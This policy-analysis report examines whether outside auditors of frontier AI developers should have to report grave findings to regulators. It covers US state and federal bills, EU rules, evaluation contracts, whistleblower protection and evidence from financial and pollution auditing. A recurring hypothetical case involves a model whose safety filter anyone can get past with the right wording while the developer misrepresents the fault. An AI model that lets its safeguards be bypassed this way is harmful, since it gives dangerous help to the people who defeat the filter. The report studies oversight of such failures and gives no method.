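California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from conducting "covered" audits from then on. A covered audit is one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 does not require anyone to have an audit, but a firm that checked a developer's compliance with SB 53 would be conducting a covered audit even if the developer had hired it voluntarily.

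The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to give the client a report that covers each deficiency, whether the client followed its own safety standards, and what the auditor could not examine. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, but nothing requires it to send the report to the state. If someone accuses the auditor of misconduct, the state may investigate and collect the information it needs, so officials could learn of a serious finding that way.

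An earlier draft of the bill would have restricted auditors more. As introduced, it would have let an auditor disclose confidential information only with the client's written permission or in listed situations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). These situations included a court-enforceable summons, an official inquiry from a regulator and disclosures that another law specifically permitted. Under that draft, the auditor in the failed-filter case could have answered a regulator's inquiry but could not have contacted the regulator first.

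The enacted law no longer contains that list. Auditors may gain little from its removal, because the law does not override confidentiality clauses in their contracts. Licensed accountants may face stricter limits than other auditors. They can satisfy many of the new requirements by following the AICPA's professional code, which includes its rule on client consent to disclosures.

The state could still use regulation to add a rule about warning the authorities. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow any further standards of professional conduct that the agency running the register adopts. Such a rule might count as one of these standards, although a client would probably argue that legislators would have written it themselves if they had wanted it. SB 813 sets up a commission to write standards for AI audits. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July covered how auditors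 assess systems and when they lose their registration, but did not include a duty to report.

Other proposals also send audit results through familiar channels. According to Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, a New York bill then still in a Senate committee, S10373, would require large developers to hire outside auditors each year and publish summaries. Under two California bills on companion chatbots, the attorney general would set professional standards for the chatbots' auditors and could share specified information from audit reports with other agencies and prosecutors. Virginia has passed a law telling officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, the name several US proposals use for specially approved auditors.

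### Federal action

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, since only a court or Congress can set aside a state statute. Six months later another order created a voluntary process for the government to review new frontier models. Neither that order nor the companies' pledge to the White House to hire auditors changes those auditors' legal position.

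Congress could change much more. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. It also proposed that licensed verification organisations audit large developers twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the US attorney general, so the government would no longer rely on the client to pass on the findings.

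The two representatives introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Of these AI proposals, it comes closest to imposing the duties that bank auditors have. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), each "very large" frontier developer would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessments and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development or use, according to BillTrack50.

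Under this duty, an auditor would report directly to an official who could act, an advantage in urgent cases that the South African rule lacks. But the threshold is high. The bill text released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and the auditor must have determined that it exists. A UK bank auditor, by contrast, must report when it reasonably believes that a serious breach may have happened. An AI auditor under the FRONTIER Act could spend weeks deciding whether a danger was impending before its 72 hours began.

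The failed-filter case could fall on either side of this line. An auditor might conclude that the danger was present, because anyone who used the right wording could already get the model's help. The developer would reply that a person also needs materials, a laboratory and some skill, and that nobody has been caught trying. If the auditor accepted this, this provision would not require it to refer the case, even if the developer had lied about the filter.

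The duty also applies only to auditors of the largest developers. Developers in the next tier would have annual independent audits, but the summary applies the 72-hour rule to the licensed organisations that assess the very large ones. The rule could therefore miss a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act would also override some state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works, welcomed its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. This approval is not very surprising, because AVERI has argued for frontier audits from the start. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

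That month the Senate text was still a draft, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees in July. The state laws therefore remain in place for now. Illinois has also tried to prevent a weaker federal standard from replacing its audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers may follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's only if it requires audits at least as rigorous. Congress could still override this condition by displacing the Illinois law altogether.

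### What the contracts allow

Where the law doesn't address what an evaluator may say, the evaluator's contract with the developer usually determines it, and the public rarely sees the terms, as Brundage and colleagues note. Besides requiring confidentiality, the developer may want to read anything the evaluator plans to publish. It also controls the evaluator's access to the model and to company records.

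OpenAI has been more open than most about these terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which it published in November 2025, explained that outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements and can publish their findings after OpenAI has reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required approval as well as review of the text because METR had received sensitive information.

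It is reasonable for a company to review a report before publication when the report might reveal how to defeat a safeguard. The same review works poorly for a warning to an authority, because the company under suspicion would read the warning first and could delay it. Permission to publish a reviewed report does not allow an evaluator to go to a government unasked. The evaluator would need a separate clause allowing that, or a law that overrode the contract.

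Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. Under such a clause, an evaluator could answer a court order without breaching its contract, but could not volunteer a warning merely because it thought the public was in danger. The clause would cover the warning if the evaluator had a legal duty to report the danger. If the law only permitted the report, the evaluator might still be liable for breach of contract unless that law also protected it from such claims.

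Business groups have accepted this exception in principle. In a letter opposing AB 1405, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations wanted auditors to have a duty of confidentiality "unless legally compelled to disclose". Although the groups did not ask for a duty to report, their wording is compatible with one. It would not allow auditors to disclose findings voluntarily.

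Evaluation organisations have also worked together, through the AI Evaluator Forum, to produce a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A common standard can help a small evaluator that would otherwise negotiate alone with a very large company. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and it cannot release evaluators from contracts they have already signed or protect them from lawsuits. To warn a government unasked, an evaluator would still need the developer's agreement in the contract.

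Anthropic has proposed looser restrictions. Its June 2026 policy framework would require developers to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture or matters of national security. It could generally publish anything else, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. It could therefore tell the public that the developer had refused to repair its filter. But it might still have to withhold the technical proof from a regulator, because the proposal, as the Assembly committee summarises it, restricts disclosure of confidential information with no exception for authorities.

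Even under a generous contract, the developer controls access to its models. An evaluator that depends on early access has to consider, before it approaches an authority, that the developer may give it less time with the next model.

### Whistleblower protection for outside evaluators

A member of an audit team might be protected even when the firm is not. This protection varies a good deal between jurisdictions, and the AI laws usually called whistleblower laws mainly protect the developer's own staff.

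SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs at the developer include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Illinois uses much the same definition. An engineer who works on the failed filter would qualify in either state, but an outside auditor who tests it is not the developer's employee. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

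California's general employment law may give the auditor's staff a little protection. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for giving the government information that the employee reasonably believes "discloses a violation of state or federal statute". Kodama and Chen present it as protection for people who report their own employer. But it does not require the violation to be the employer's own, so an audit firm in San Francisco that dismissed a junior tester for reporting a client's breach of SB 53 could well be breaking the law. The section would not prevent the client from dropping the firm.

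AB 1405 could have made this protection explicit, but its whistleblower clause protects an audit firm's employees only when they report that the firm has broken the rules for auditors, such as by hiding a conflict of interest. It does not protect a tester who reports that a client's model is dangerous.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals from liability under trade secret law if they confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, and an audit firm could not safely rely on it because it refers to an individual. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect individual contractors who report AI dangers as well as breaches, but it wouldn't cover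 firms either.

European law goes further. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report breaches at an organisation they dealt with through work, even if they never worked for it. An employee of an evaluation company in Berlin who reasonably believed that a developer had failed to control a serious risk could therefore tell the authorities. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove this right if the employee reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also forbids retaliation against a whistleblower's employer, which gives the evaluation company some indirect protection.

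Signatories to the EU code of practice make a broader promise in measure 8.3. They commit not to retaliate, including through legal action, against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if the person acquired it through work done for the signatory and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The wording seems wide enough to include an outside evaluator hired by the developer, although Kodama and Chen summarise it as protection for employees. Because the measure refers to risks, the evaluator would not need to identify a breach of the law.

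If that reading is correct, the auditor in the failed-filter case could warn the AI Office about a developer that had signed the code, and the developer would break its commitment by suing. This is the strongest protection outside evaluators have in any current AI instrument, but it is much weaker than the protection UK auditors of financial firms have. Because the code is voluntary, an evaluator who was sued might find it hard to rely on the commitment in court, particularly in the United States. It could be even harder to prove that a developer switched evaluators the next year as punishment.

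### Proposals for sharing audit results

In the most detailed proposal for frontier audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the public receive a summary or a redacted report, while the full report goes to the developer's board, its executives and, "in some cases", regulators. This would improve on the Illinois arrangement when the regulator received the full report, but the proposal covers only how finished reports are distributed.

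The paper's eight recommended next steps include legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but not a duty to report grave findings directly to regulators. The safe harbours could make it less risky for auditors to approach an authority if legislators made them cover warnings to regulators as well as testing. The paper also recommends that audit conclusions expire when the facts behind them change, and that systems be monitored continuously between full audits. Auditors who watched a system all year would find more problems between reports, so the lack of a rule on how to handle those problems would become more awkward.

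The UK has imposed a reporting duty on bank auditors since 1994 but has no equivalent for AI auditors. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international "Manchester Compact" that would cover, among other things, the disclosure of AI risks and incidents and independent checks on AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain intends to pursue the compact through its 2027 G20 presidency, and Burnham has indicated that the compact's principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Auditors would have no new duty under the compact until a country wrote one into its own law.

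## Do clients hide more from an auditor who must report, or refuse access?

Outside evaluators of frontier models mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. If evaluators had a duty to report, developers might show them less, and the evaluators might then catch fewer dangers. There is little evidence on whether clients behave this way, and hardly any of it comes from the managers who decide what to show. This objection to a reporting duty is fairly weak for audits that the law requires, but much stronger for voluntary evaluations, which a developer can narrow or drop.

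### How a duty to report could backfire

The objection is that a client who expects the auditor to report what it learns will share less, so the auditor will find less and the company will fix fewer problems. The objection fails if any one of these steps doesn't follow from the one before.

A client will expect a report only if it knows about the duty and thinks the information it reveals would trigger one. A US public company that plans to correct its accounts has little to fear, because a correction prevents a report to the SEC. In South Africa a correction comes too late to prevent the first report, so even a well-meaning client has some reason to be careful. The authority's likely response also matters, since a developer that expects a confidential talk about repairs will worry less than one that expects a fine.

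The client must also be able to withhold information and gain by doing so. Hiding a problem is risky if the auditor may find it anyway, because a fault that management could have fixed then becomes evidence of dishonesty. Under the UK standard for financial firms, such evidence is a reason for the auditor to go to the regulator without warning the client. Staff may also disagree with management about what to share. Managers might tell engineers to answer only direct questions, but an engineer whose warnings they have ignored may be more eager to talk to an auditor who has to pass those warnings on.

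How much the auditor then misses depends on how much it relies on what people tell it. In the failed-filter case, if the developer had been less open but had still let the auditors test the real system, they would have found the fault but not the evidence about management's conduct.

Finally, the hidden problems must be ones that the company would have fixed after a private conversation with its auditor. If management would have refused to fix a problem, hiding it from an auditor who has no duty to report changes little. The main loss comes when a developer wants to fix a fault, doesn't know how, and would have asked its auditor for advice if its lawyers had not told it to keep quiet.

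A developer can't decline a compulsory audit, which would otherwise be the easiest way to avoid scrutiny, and under the Illinois law, refusing the auditor access outright would also be illegal. But a legal right to information is less effective against a developer that leaves things out than against one that refuses access, because the auditor has to know what to ask for. A developer could hand over 40,000 pages, answer every question truthfully and never mention the filter.

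Clients would probably be less afraid of an auditor who had a right to report instead of a duty. However, this is partly because they would expect the auditor not to use that right, so regulators would receive fewer warnings even though clients would be more open with the auditor.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how a loss of candour trades off against the benefits of a duty to report. Suppose auditors examine 100 companies, 10 of which have a grave problem. Without the duty, the auditors find eight of the ten problems and the companies fix half of those. With the duty, companies fix 80 per cent of the problems auditors find, either to avoid a report or because the authority orders a repair.

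| | Grave problems found | Share of these fixed | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Duty, clients as open as before | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
| Duty, clients somewhat less open | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Duty, break-even point | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Duty, clients much less open | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |

The duty does more harm than good only if the number of problems the auditors find falls from eight of the ten to fewer than five.

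The break-even point depends heavily on how many problems companies would fix without the duty. In general, the duty does net harm once detection falls by a larger proportion than this:

1 − (share fixed without the duty ÷ share fixed with it)

If companies already fixed 70 per cent of the problems their auditors raised, the duty would break even at seven problems found, so losing a single finding would cancel its benefit. At 30 per cent, it would break even at three. American accountants say companies usually correct a problem once an auditor complains. If so, a duty would add little, and even a small loss of candour could outweigh the benefit.

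The 80 per cent figure may be too high, since most of the irregularities that South African auditors reported were still continuing a month later. If the duty raised the share of problems fixed only from 50 to 60 per cent, a one-sixth fall in detection would cancel the gain. If nobody acts on the reports, the duty could still make clients secretive while achieving very little.

The example also leaves out problems that companies repair without telling the auditor. If companies fixed a fifth of the problems that auditors missed, the break-even point would drop from five problems found to four. On the other hand, clients might become more guarded in the 90 audits with no grave problem, and auditors would then hear less about smaller faults well below the reporting threshold.

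In a voluntary system, companies can also leave, and those that know they have a grave problem have the most reason to. Suppose that detection stays at 80 per cent in the remaining audits, but some of the ten companies with grave problems stop having audits. With the duty, about 4.5 problems are fixed if three companies leave and about 3.8 if four leave, compared with 4 without the duty.

### What South African auditors say

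If a duty to report makes clients less candid with auditors, the effect should be easier to see in South Africa than in the United States, because South African clients can't prevent a report by correcting the problem. For *Whistle-blowing by external auditors* (2014), Maroun and Atkins interviewed 30 people in 2011 and 2012, for between 45 minutes and three hours each. Fifteen were audit partners and two were specialists in standards or compliance. The other 13 were users of audit reports, including institutional investors, audit committee members and people who work on regulation or reviews.

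Two of the audit partners said that complying with the duty could damage relations with a client and make the work less profitable. Others thought the duty helped. One partner called the law a possible "escape hatch" for an auditor in a difficult position with a client, because the auditor can say it was forced to report. A standards and compliance specialist thought the duty kept clients "on their toes", because they could not avoid a report by arguing that a matter was too small. An audit committee member agreed that companies did a little more than before to stay out of trouble.

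The article describes no client that withheld information because of the duty. This is only mildly reassuring, because Maroun and Atkins were studying whether the duty adds to public confidence in auditors, not whether it affects candour. They list no company executives among the interviewees. The closest were audit committee members, who oversee the managers who decide what the auditor sees but don't make those decisions themselves. Auditors' own accounts are weak evidence on this question, because auditors can't easily notice what a client has successfully hidden.

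Two other interview-based articles suggest that the duty may be less demanding in practice than on paper. In *Section 45 of the Auditing Profession Act* (2014), Maroun and Atkins conclude that the duty may improve audits but can become more symbolic than practical when auditors apply it legalistically or only for appearances. Their *Whistle-blowing by external auditors in South Africa* (2014) describes some resistance to the law and warns that it may partly create "the illusion of active reporting". If clients expect only token reports, they have little reason to hide anything, and we could not infer from their continued openness how they would respond if auditors took the duty more seriously.

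South Africa also changed its rule in a way that could provide a better test. Under the law before 2005, an auditor who suspected an irregularity wrote first to the person in charge of the client, and told the regulator only if still not satisfied 30 days later. A commission of inquiry feared that auditors and clients would use the 30 days to avoid a report, and the new law removed the waiting period. If the change made clients more secretive, auditors should have stated more often afterwards that they could not obtain enough evidence. Researchers could check audit reports from the years around the change for such a rise, although other audit reforms at the time would make the result harder to interpret.

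A further change made it easier for some companies to avoid the duty altogether. Maroun and Wainer (2013), in *To report or not to report*, explain that since May 2011 South African law has required audits mainly of public companies and of others with enough economic or social importance. Many private companies can choose a lighter "independent review" instead, and some need neither. Under the regulator's guidance, the auditors' duty to report does not cover a review by an outside accountant who is not also the company's auditor. Company regulations contain a separate reporting duty, but they define an irregularity differently.

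Maroun and Wainer argue that the regulator has read the law too narrowly, since a review also ends in a professional opinion. They had no figures on how many companies would give up their audits, and a company might do so just to save money. But a client can escape a duty to report by buying a service that the duty doesn't cover, without refusing to answer any questions.

### How clients manage what auditors see

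Clients also influence what auditors see for reasons unrelated to a duty to report. In *When the client is a former auditor*, Daoust and Malsch studied 36 former auditors who had moved to companies where they dealt with auditors as clients. They found that these former auditors used their inside knowledge to help and influence the audit in six ways. One was filtering information, while others were friendlier, such as building a bond with the auditors or coaching them.

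This study is useful because its participants work for the client. It shows that some clients filter information, so we can't assume, in a fair comparison, that auditors without a duty to report see everything. But the participants knew better than most managers what an auditor looks for, and the study was not designed to test whether a duty to report makes filtering worse.

An experiment could test that more directly. Researchers could give experienced managers the records of an imaginary company with several hidden faults, tell a random half of them that the auditor must report serious findings, and count how many faults each group disclosed. The managers would have no real career or company at stake, so the size of the effect would be unreliable. The experiment could still show which kinds of duty make people most cautious, for example whether a chance to correct the fault first removes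 most of the difference.

### The SEC's proposal for lawyers

American lawyers argued in 2002 that clients would be less candid with them if they had to report wrongdoing, after the SEC proposed that they should sometimes alert it to a client's misconduct. Following the Enron scandal, a group of legal academics had urged the SEC to make companies' lawyers report misconduct to management. The SEC's general counsel replied that such a significant change should come from Congress, which then included the requirement in section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

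Section 307 required the SEC to mandate "up-the-ladder" reporting. A lawyer who has evidence of a serious violation must take it to the company's chief lawyer or chief executive and, if the response is inadequate, to the board or a committee of independent directors. In *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), the SEC proposed adding a step outside the company, which Congress had not explicitly asked for.

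This extra step would have applied if the company still gave no adequate response and the lawyer reasonably believed that a serious violation was continuing or about to happen, and was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. An outside lawyer would then have had to stop representing the company, tell the SEC within one business day that this was for "professional considerations", and disown any document filed with the SEC that they had helped prepare and believed might be seriously misleading. An in-house lawyer would also have had to disown such documents but could have kept the job. If the violation was already over, both kinds of lawyer could have chosen whether to act.

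The proposal became known as "noisy withdrawal" because the lawyer's notice would alert the SEC that something was wrong without identifying the problem. The notice would therefore reveal much less than a bank auditor's report does.

More commenters opposed the proposal than supported it, according to the summary in the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003). The American Bar Association warned of "driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society predicted that clients would exclude lawyers from meetings where they might learn of a violation. If they did, the proposal would also have weakened the up-the-ladder rule, since lawyers can't warn the board about violations they don't know of. Other opponents argued that the SEC lacked the legal authority, that the proposal conflicted with the states' ethical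 rules for lawyers, or that it would make foreign lawyers break the law in their own countries.

Supporters replied that up-the-ladder reporting needed a further step when a company's board refused to act. The law professors Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002) backed the proposal in *Comments of Susan P. Koniak, Roger C. Cramton and George M. Cohen*. Another commenter, William Simon, thought that even stricter duties would fit "the most plausible interpretation of corporate interests in confidentiality". This argument depends on the lawyer's client being the company rather than its managers, since a company gains nothing from secrecy that lets its managers ruin it.

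The campaign group Public Citizen rejected the charge that the proposal would undermine confidentiality. It argued that the proposal was compatible with the accepted limits on keeping clients' secrets, citing the American Bar Association's own model rules and the standards of most states.

The disclosures that the two sides were arguing about were expected to be rare. The SEC estimated that lawyers and companies would make about ten a year, from some 18,200 companies and funds. Supporters could argue that this gave an ordinary client little reason to become secretive, though a client may still worry about an unlikely report if the consequences would be severe. Managers with something to hide would also know that their risk was higher than average.

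In January 2003 the SEC adopted the up-the-ladder rule and put off a decision on noisy withdrawal. It also suggested an alternative under which the lawyer would withdraw and the company would have to announce this publicly within two business days. If the company didn't, the lawyer could tell the SEC but would not have to. The alternative would have required stronger evidence before a lawyer had to withdraw. This plan avoided making lawyers inform on their clients, but a public announcement might have alarmed a client more than a notice to the SEC.

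By March 2022 the SEC had still adopted only the up-the-ladder rule, according to *Are You The Gatekeeper?* by Lindenbaum, Lindholm and Curran. Halper, Hogan and colleagues report in *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* that SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee called section 307 an "unfulfilled mandate" that month. The lawyers' prediction about their clients had therefore gone untested for nearly twenty years. The episode shows that the candour argument can help an organised profession resist a duty to report, but it doesn't show that the argument is right.

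### Why auditors are not in the same position

Even if the lawyers were right about their clients, their argument would apply less well to auditors. A client tells its lawyer damaging facts to get advice or a defence, and the SEC did not want to discourage companies from seeking legal advice. An auditor's job is to let outsiders rely on what a company says about itself. An auditor that keeps quiet about a serious deception protects the client at the expense of the people the audit is meant to serve.

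An auditor can also respond to secrecy in a way that a lawyer can't. Managers who shut their lawyer out of a meeting may suffer no immediate consequence, but if they withhold evidence from their auditor, the auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, which a listed company badly needs. Congress had already treated the two professions differently by requiring auditors of public companies to report, a duty that was nearly seven years old when the SEC proposed noisy withdrawal for lawyers.

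AI auditors do not always fit this description. A developer may bring in outside experts before a release to find faults that its own staff missed and to suggest repairs. These experts are partly advisers, so the developer benefits from being open with them, much as a client does with a lawyer, and it may not need a clean opinion from them. The candour objection is therefore stronger for this kind of early testing than for an audit meant to inform the public whether a developer has kept its promises.

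### How access to AI developers could narrow

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the inside of models, training processes, records of how the developer uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Without a legal right of access, auditors get these only if the developer agrees. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found that all had some way to obtain confidential information, for instance by letting inspectors enter a facility and examine its records.

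AI auditors also find it harder than accountants do to check what a client tells them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company. The auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor that can't reliably detect deception has more to lose if a duty to report makes developers less honest.

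A developer that wanted to reveal less would seldom need to refuse access openly. In the failed-filter case, it could narrow the assignment to measuring how often the filter blocks a fixed list of requests, which would leave the auditors no reason to try other wordings or read internal messages. It could also give them access so late that they had time for only the most obvious tests before the release date.

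The version of the model also matters. Auditors who test an older version, or one with extra safeguards, may get accurate results that don't apply to the system people use. An auditor who can see only the public product can't examine a more capable model that the developer runs internally. A developer may have practical reasons for any of these limits, such as ongoing changes to the model, so the auditor often can't tell whether the developer is hiding something.

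Some methods of protecting legitimate secrets would make selective disclosure easier. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly, which could let an auditor learn from thousands of internal messages without reading the developer's trade secrets. But if the developer chooses the messages and controls the system that summarises them, the auditor may never see the warning about the filter. The auditor would need some way to check the summary, such as reading a random sample of the originals on the developer's premises.

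The developer might also restrict interviews by choosing which engineers the auditor meets or having a company lawyer sit in. It might tell staff to discuss safety problems by telephone instead of in writing. This could do more damage than refusing to share documents, because engineers use written records to track and repair faults. The developer's own safety work would suffer even if no auditor ever asked for the records.

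Developers already use contracts to limit what evaluators can do. But evaluators have no duty to report under current AI law, so these limits can't be a reaction to one. They show that developers could restrict access, but not how many would do so because of a reporting duty.

Even if audits were compulsory, a developer would still have some ways to resist them. Under Illinois law, it could argue that a particular set of messages was not "reasonably necessary" for the audit, or take weeks to produce them. The constant access to records in the proposed FRONTIER Act would make such delays harder to defend, but auditors would still have to work out which records to ask for.

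The Illinois audits could provide a baseline, because they begin in 2028 without a duty to report. Auditors could log what they asked for, when they received it, and what the developer withheld or replaced with a summary. If Congress or another state later imposed a duty, researchers could compare the logs from before and after. A rise in delays and refusals would support the objection that a duty to report makes clients less candid, though the logs would miss anything the auditors didn't know to request.

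## What does a reporting duty do to the market for audits?

An auditor who reports a client may lose that client's fees, and perhaps other clients' fees too. A duty that binds every auditor reduces the risk of losing other clients, because they can no longer find a firm that promises to keep quiet, though they can still look for one that finds fewer problems. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that honest reporting depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

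### Why discretion wins clients

Suppose there are three equally skilled AI audit firms, none of which has a duty to report. One publicly promises to tell the authorities about any grave danger it finds. A developer that doubts its own safeguards will hire one of the other two, and even a confident developer has little reason to accept the extra risk. The strict firm loses business without making its competitors any stricter. It can also quietly drop its promise when it might lose its largest client.

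If the law requires all three firms to report, a developer gains nothing by avoiding the one that said it would. A developer may still dismiss an auditor for reporting a fault, out of anger or to warn the next one. But dismissal achieves less than it would without the duty, because the replacement would also have to report the fault if it found it.

Audit firms can still compete on leniency in two ways. Most reporting duties don't require auditors to search for problems, so a client can choose a firm that doesn't look very hard. Firms also differ in what they consider serious enough to report, so a client can choose one with a reputation for judging findings leniently.

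The expected penalty for silence also has to exceed the fees a firm would lose by reporting. If a report would cost a firm $3 million in future fees, and silence risks a fine of $15 million, the firm is better off financially staying silent whenever the chance of being caught is below one in five. A firm that would go bankrupt long before paying $15 million is deterred even less by the fine. Suspending its auditors, as the SEC has done in most of its settled cases over missing reports, is a more serious threat to such a firm.

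### What criticising clients costs an auditor

It is hard to find out how many auditors keep a client after reporting it to a regulator, because the reports are usually confidential. GAO counted the early US reports under section 10A but did not count how many of the auditors still worked for the same company a year later. The best evidence is about criticism that auditors publish.

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors of larger US listed companies have had to give an opinion on the company's internal controls, the checks that should catch errors in its accounts. If an auditor finds a weakness that could let a material error through, it must publish an adverse opinion. In *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (2022), Cowle and Rowe studied what happens to an audit firm's local office when that office publishes more of these opinions. Their data covered 885 offices of 358 firms over 13 years, according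 to NASBA, the association of US state accountancy boards.

Earlier research had found that a company is more likely to dismiss its auditor after an adverse opinion. Cowle and Rowe (2019) wanted to know how other clients react, so they excluded from their growth figures any client that left after receiving an adverse opinion. In the working version of their paper, they found that each additional adverse opinion was associated with 2.2 per cent lower growth in an office's clients over the next year and 6.1 per cent lower growth in its fees. The slower growth lasted two years and was more marked when the criticised client was large or the weakness was severe.

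Clients that left offices with many adverse opinions tended to move to offices with few. In the published version, Cowle and Rowe add that auditors recovered some of their lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions. These are correlations, and something else, such as a struggling local economy, might both slow an office's growth and lead to adverse opinions. But it is hard to explain why clients moved in that direction unless some were looking for a lenient auditor.

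The finding counts against the argument that a universal duty protects strict auditors. The law already required every auditor in the study to publish an adverse opinion on finding a material weakness, and the offices that issued these opinions more often still grew more slowly. Deciding whether a weakness is material takes judgement, so clients can shop for a more lenient auditor. A reporting duty with a vague threshold would probably have the same problem. A duty with obvious triggers, such as the auditor's refusal to sign the accounts, leaves less room for such shopping.

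Confidential reports should do less damage to an auditor's reputation than published criticism, because other clients may never hear of them. This protection would be weaker in frontier AI, where a few developers recruit from the same pool of staff, so news of a report could easily spread.

Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners* describes later research, again involving Cowle, which found that partners who signed adverse opinions also suffered in their own careers, especially when the client was important or the judgement subjective. A reporting duty may bind the whole firm, but the decision to report usually starts with a partner who has a personal reason to hesitate.

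A reputation for exposing wrongdoing may not bring in enough new work to make up for this. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that the reputational rewards for exposing fraud are generally weak, except for journalists, and that detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on auditors or the SEC.

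### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

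Everyone involved thought the audit system worked badly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper testing at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform in a sample of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones.

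| Part of the reform | What the researchers did | What it made harder |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | They allocated auditors to factories at random. | Shopping for a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one |
| Payment | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. | Tying the fee to a good result, or bidding so low that no one could afford to test |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. | Inventing readings |
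| Accuracy bonus (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. | Being careless at no cost |

To see how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also had colleges re-check some of the other factories near the end, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal.

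Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors working under the new rules placed 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

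About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories, mostly because of cleaner waste water. J-PAL, the research centre to which the economists belong, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the proportion of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

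The way the regulator enforced the limit explains this pattern. It seldom threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for a small breach, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore made much more difference to extreme polluters than to factories slightly over the limit. AI developers would presumably also respond most to reports they expected an authority to act on.

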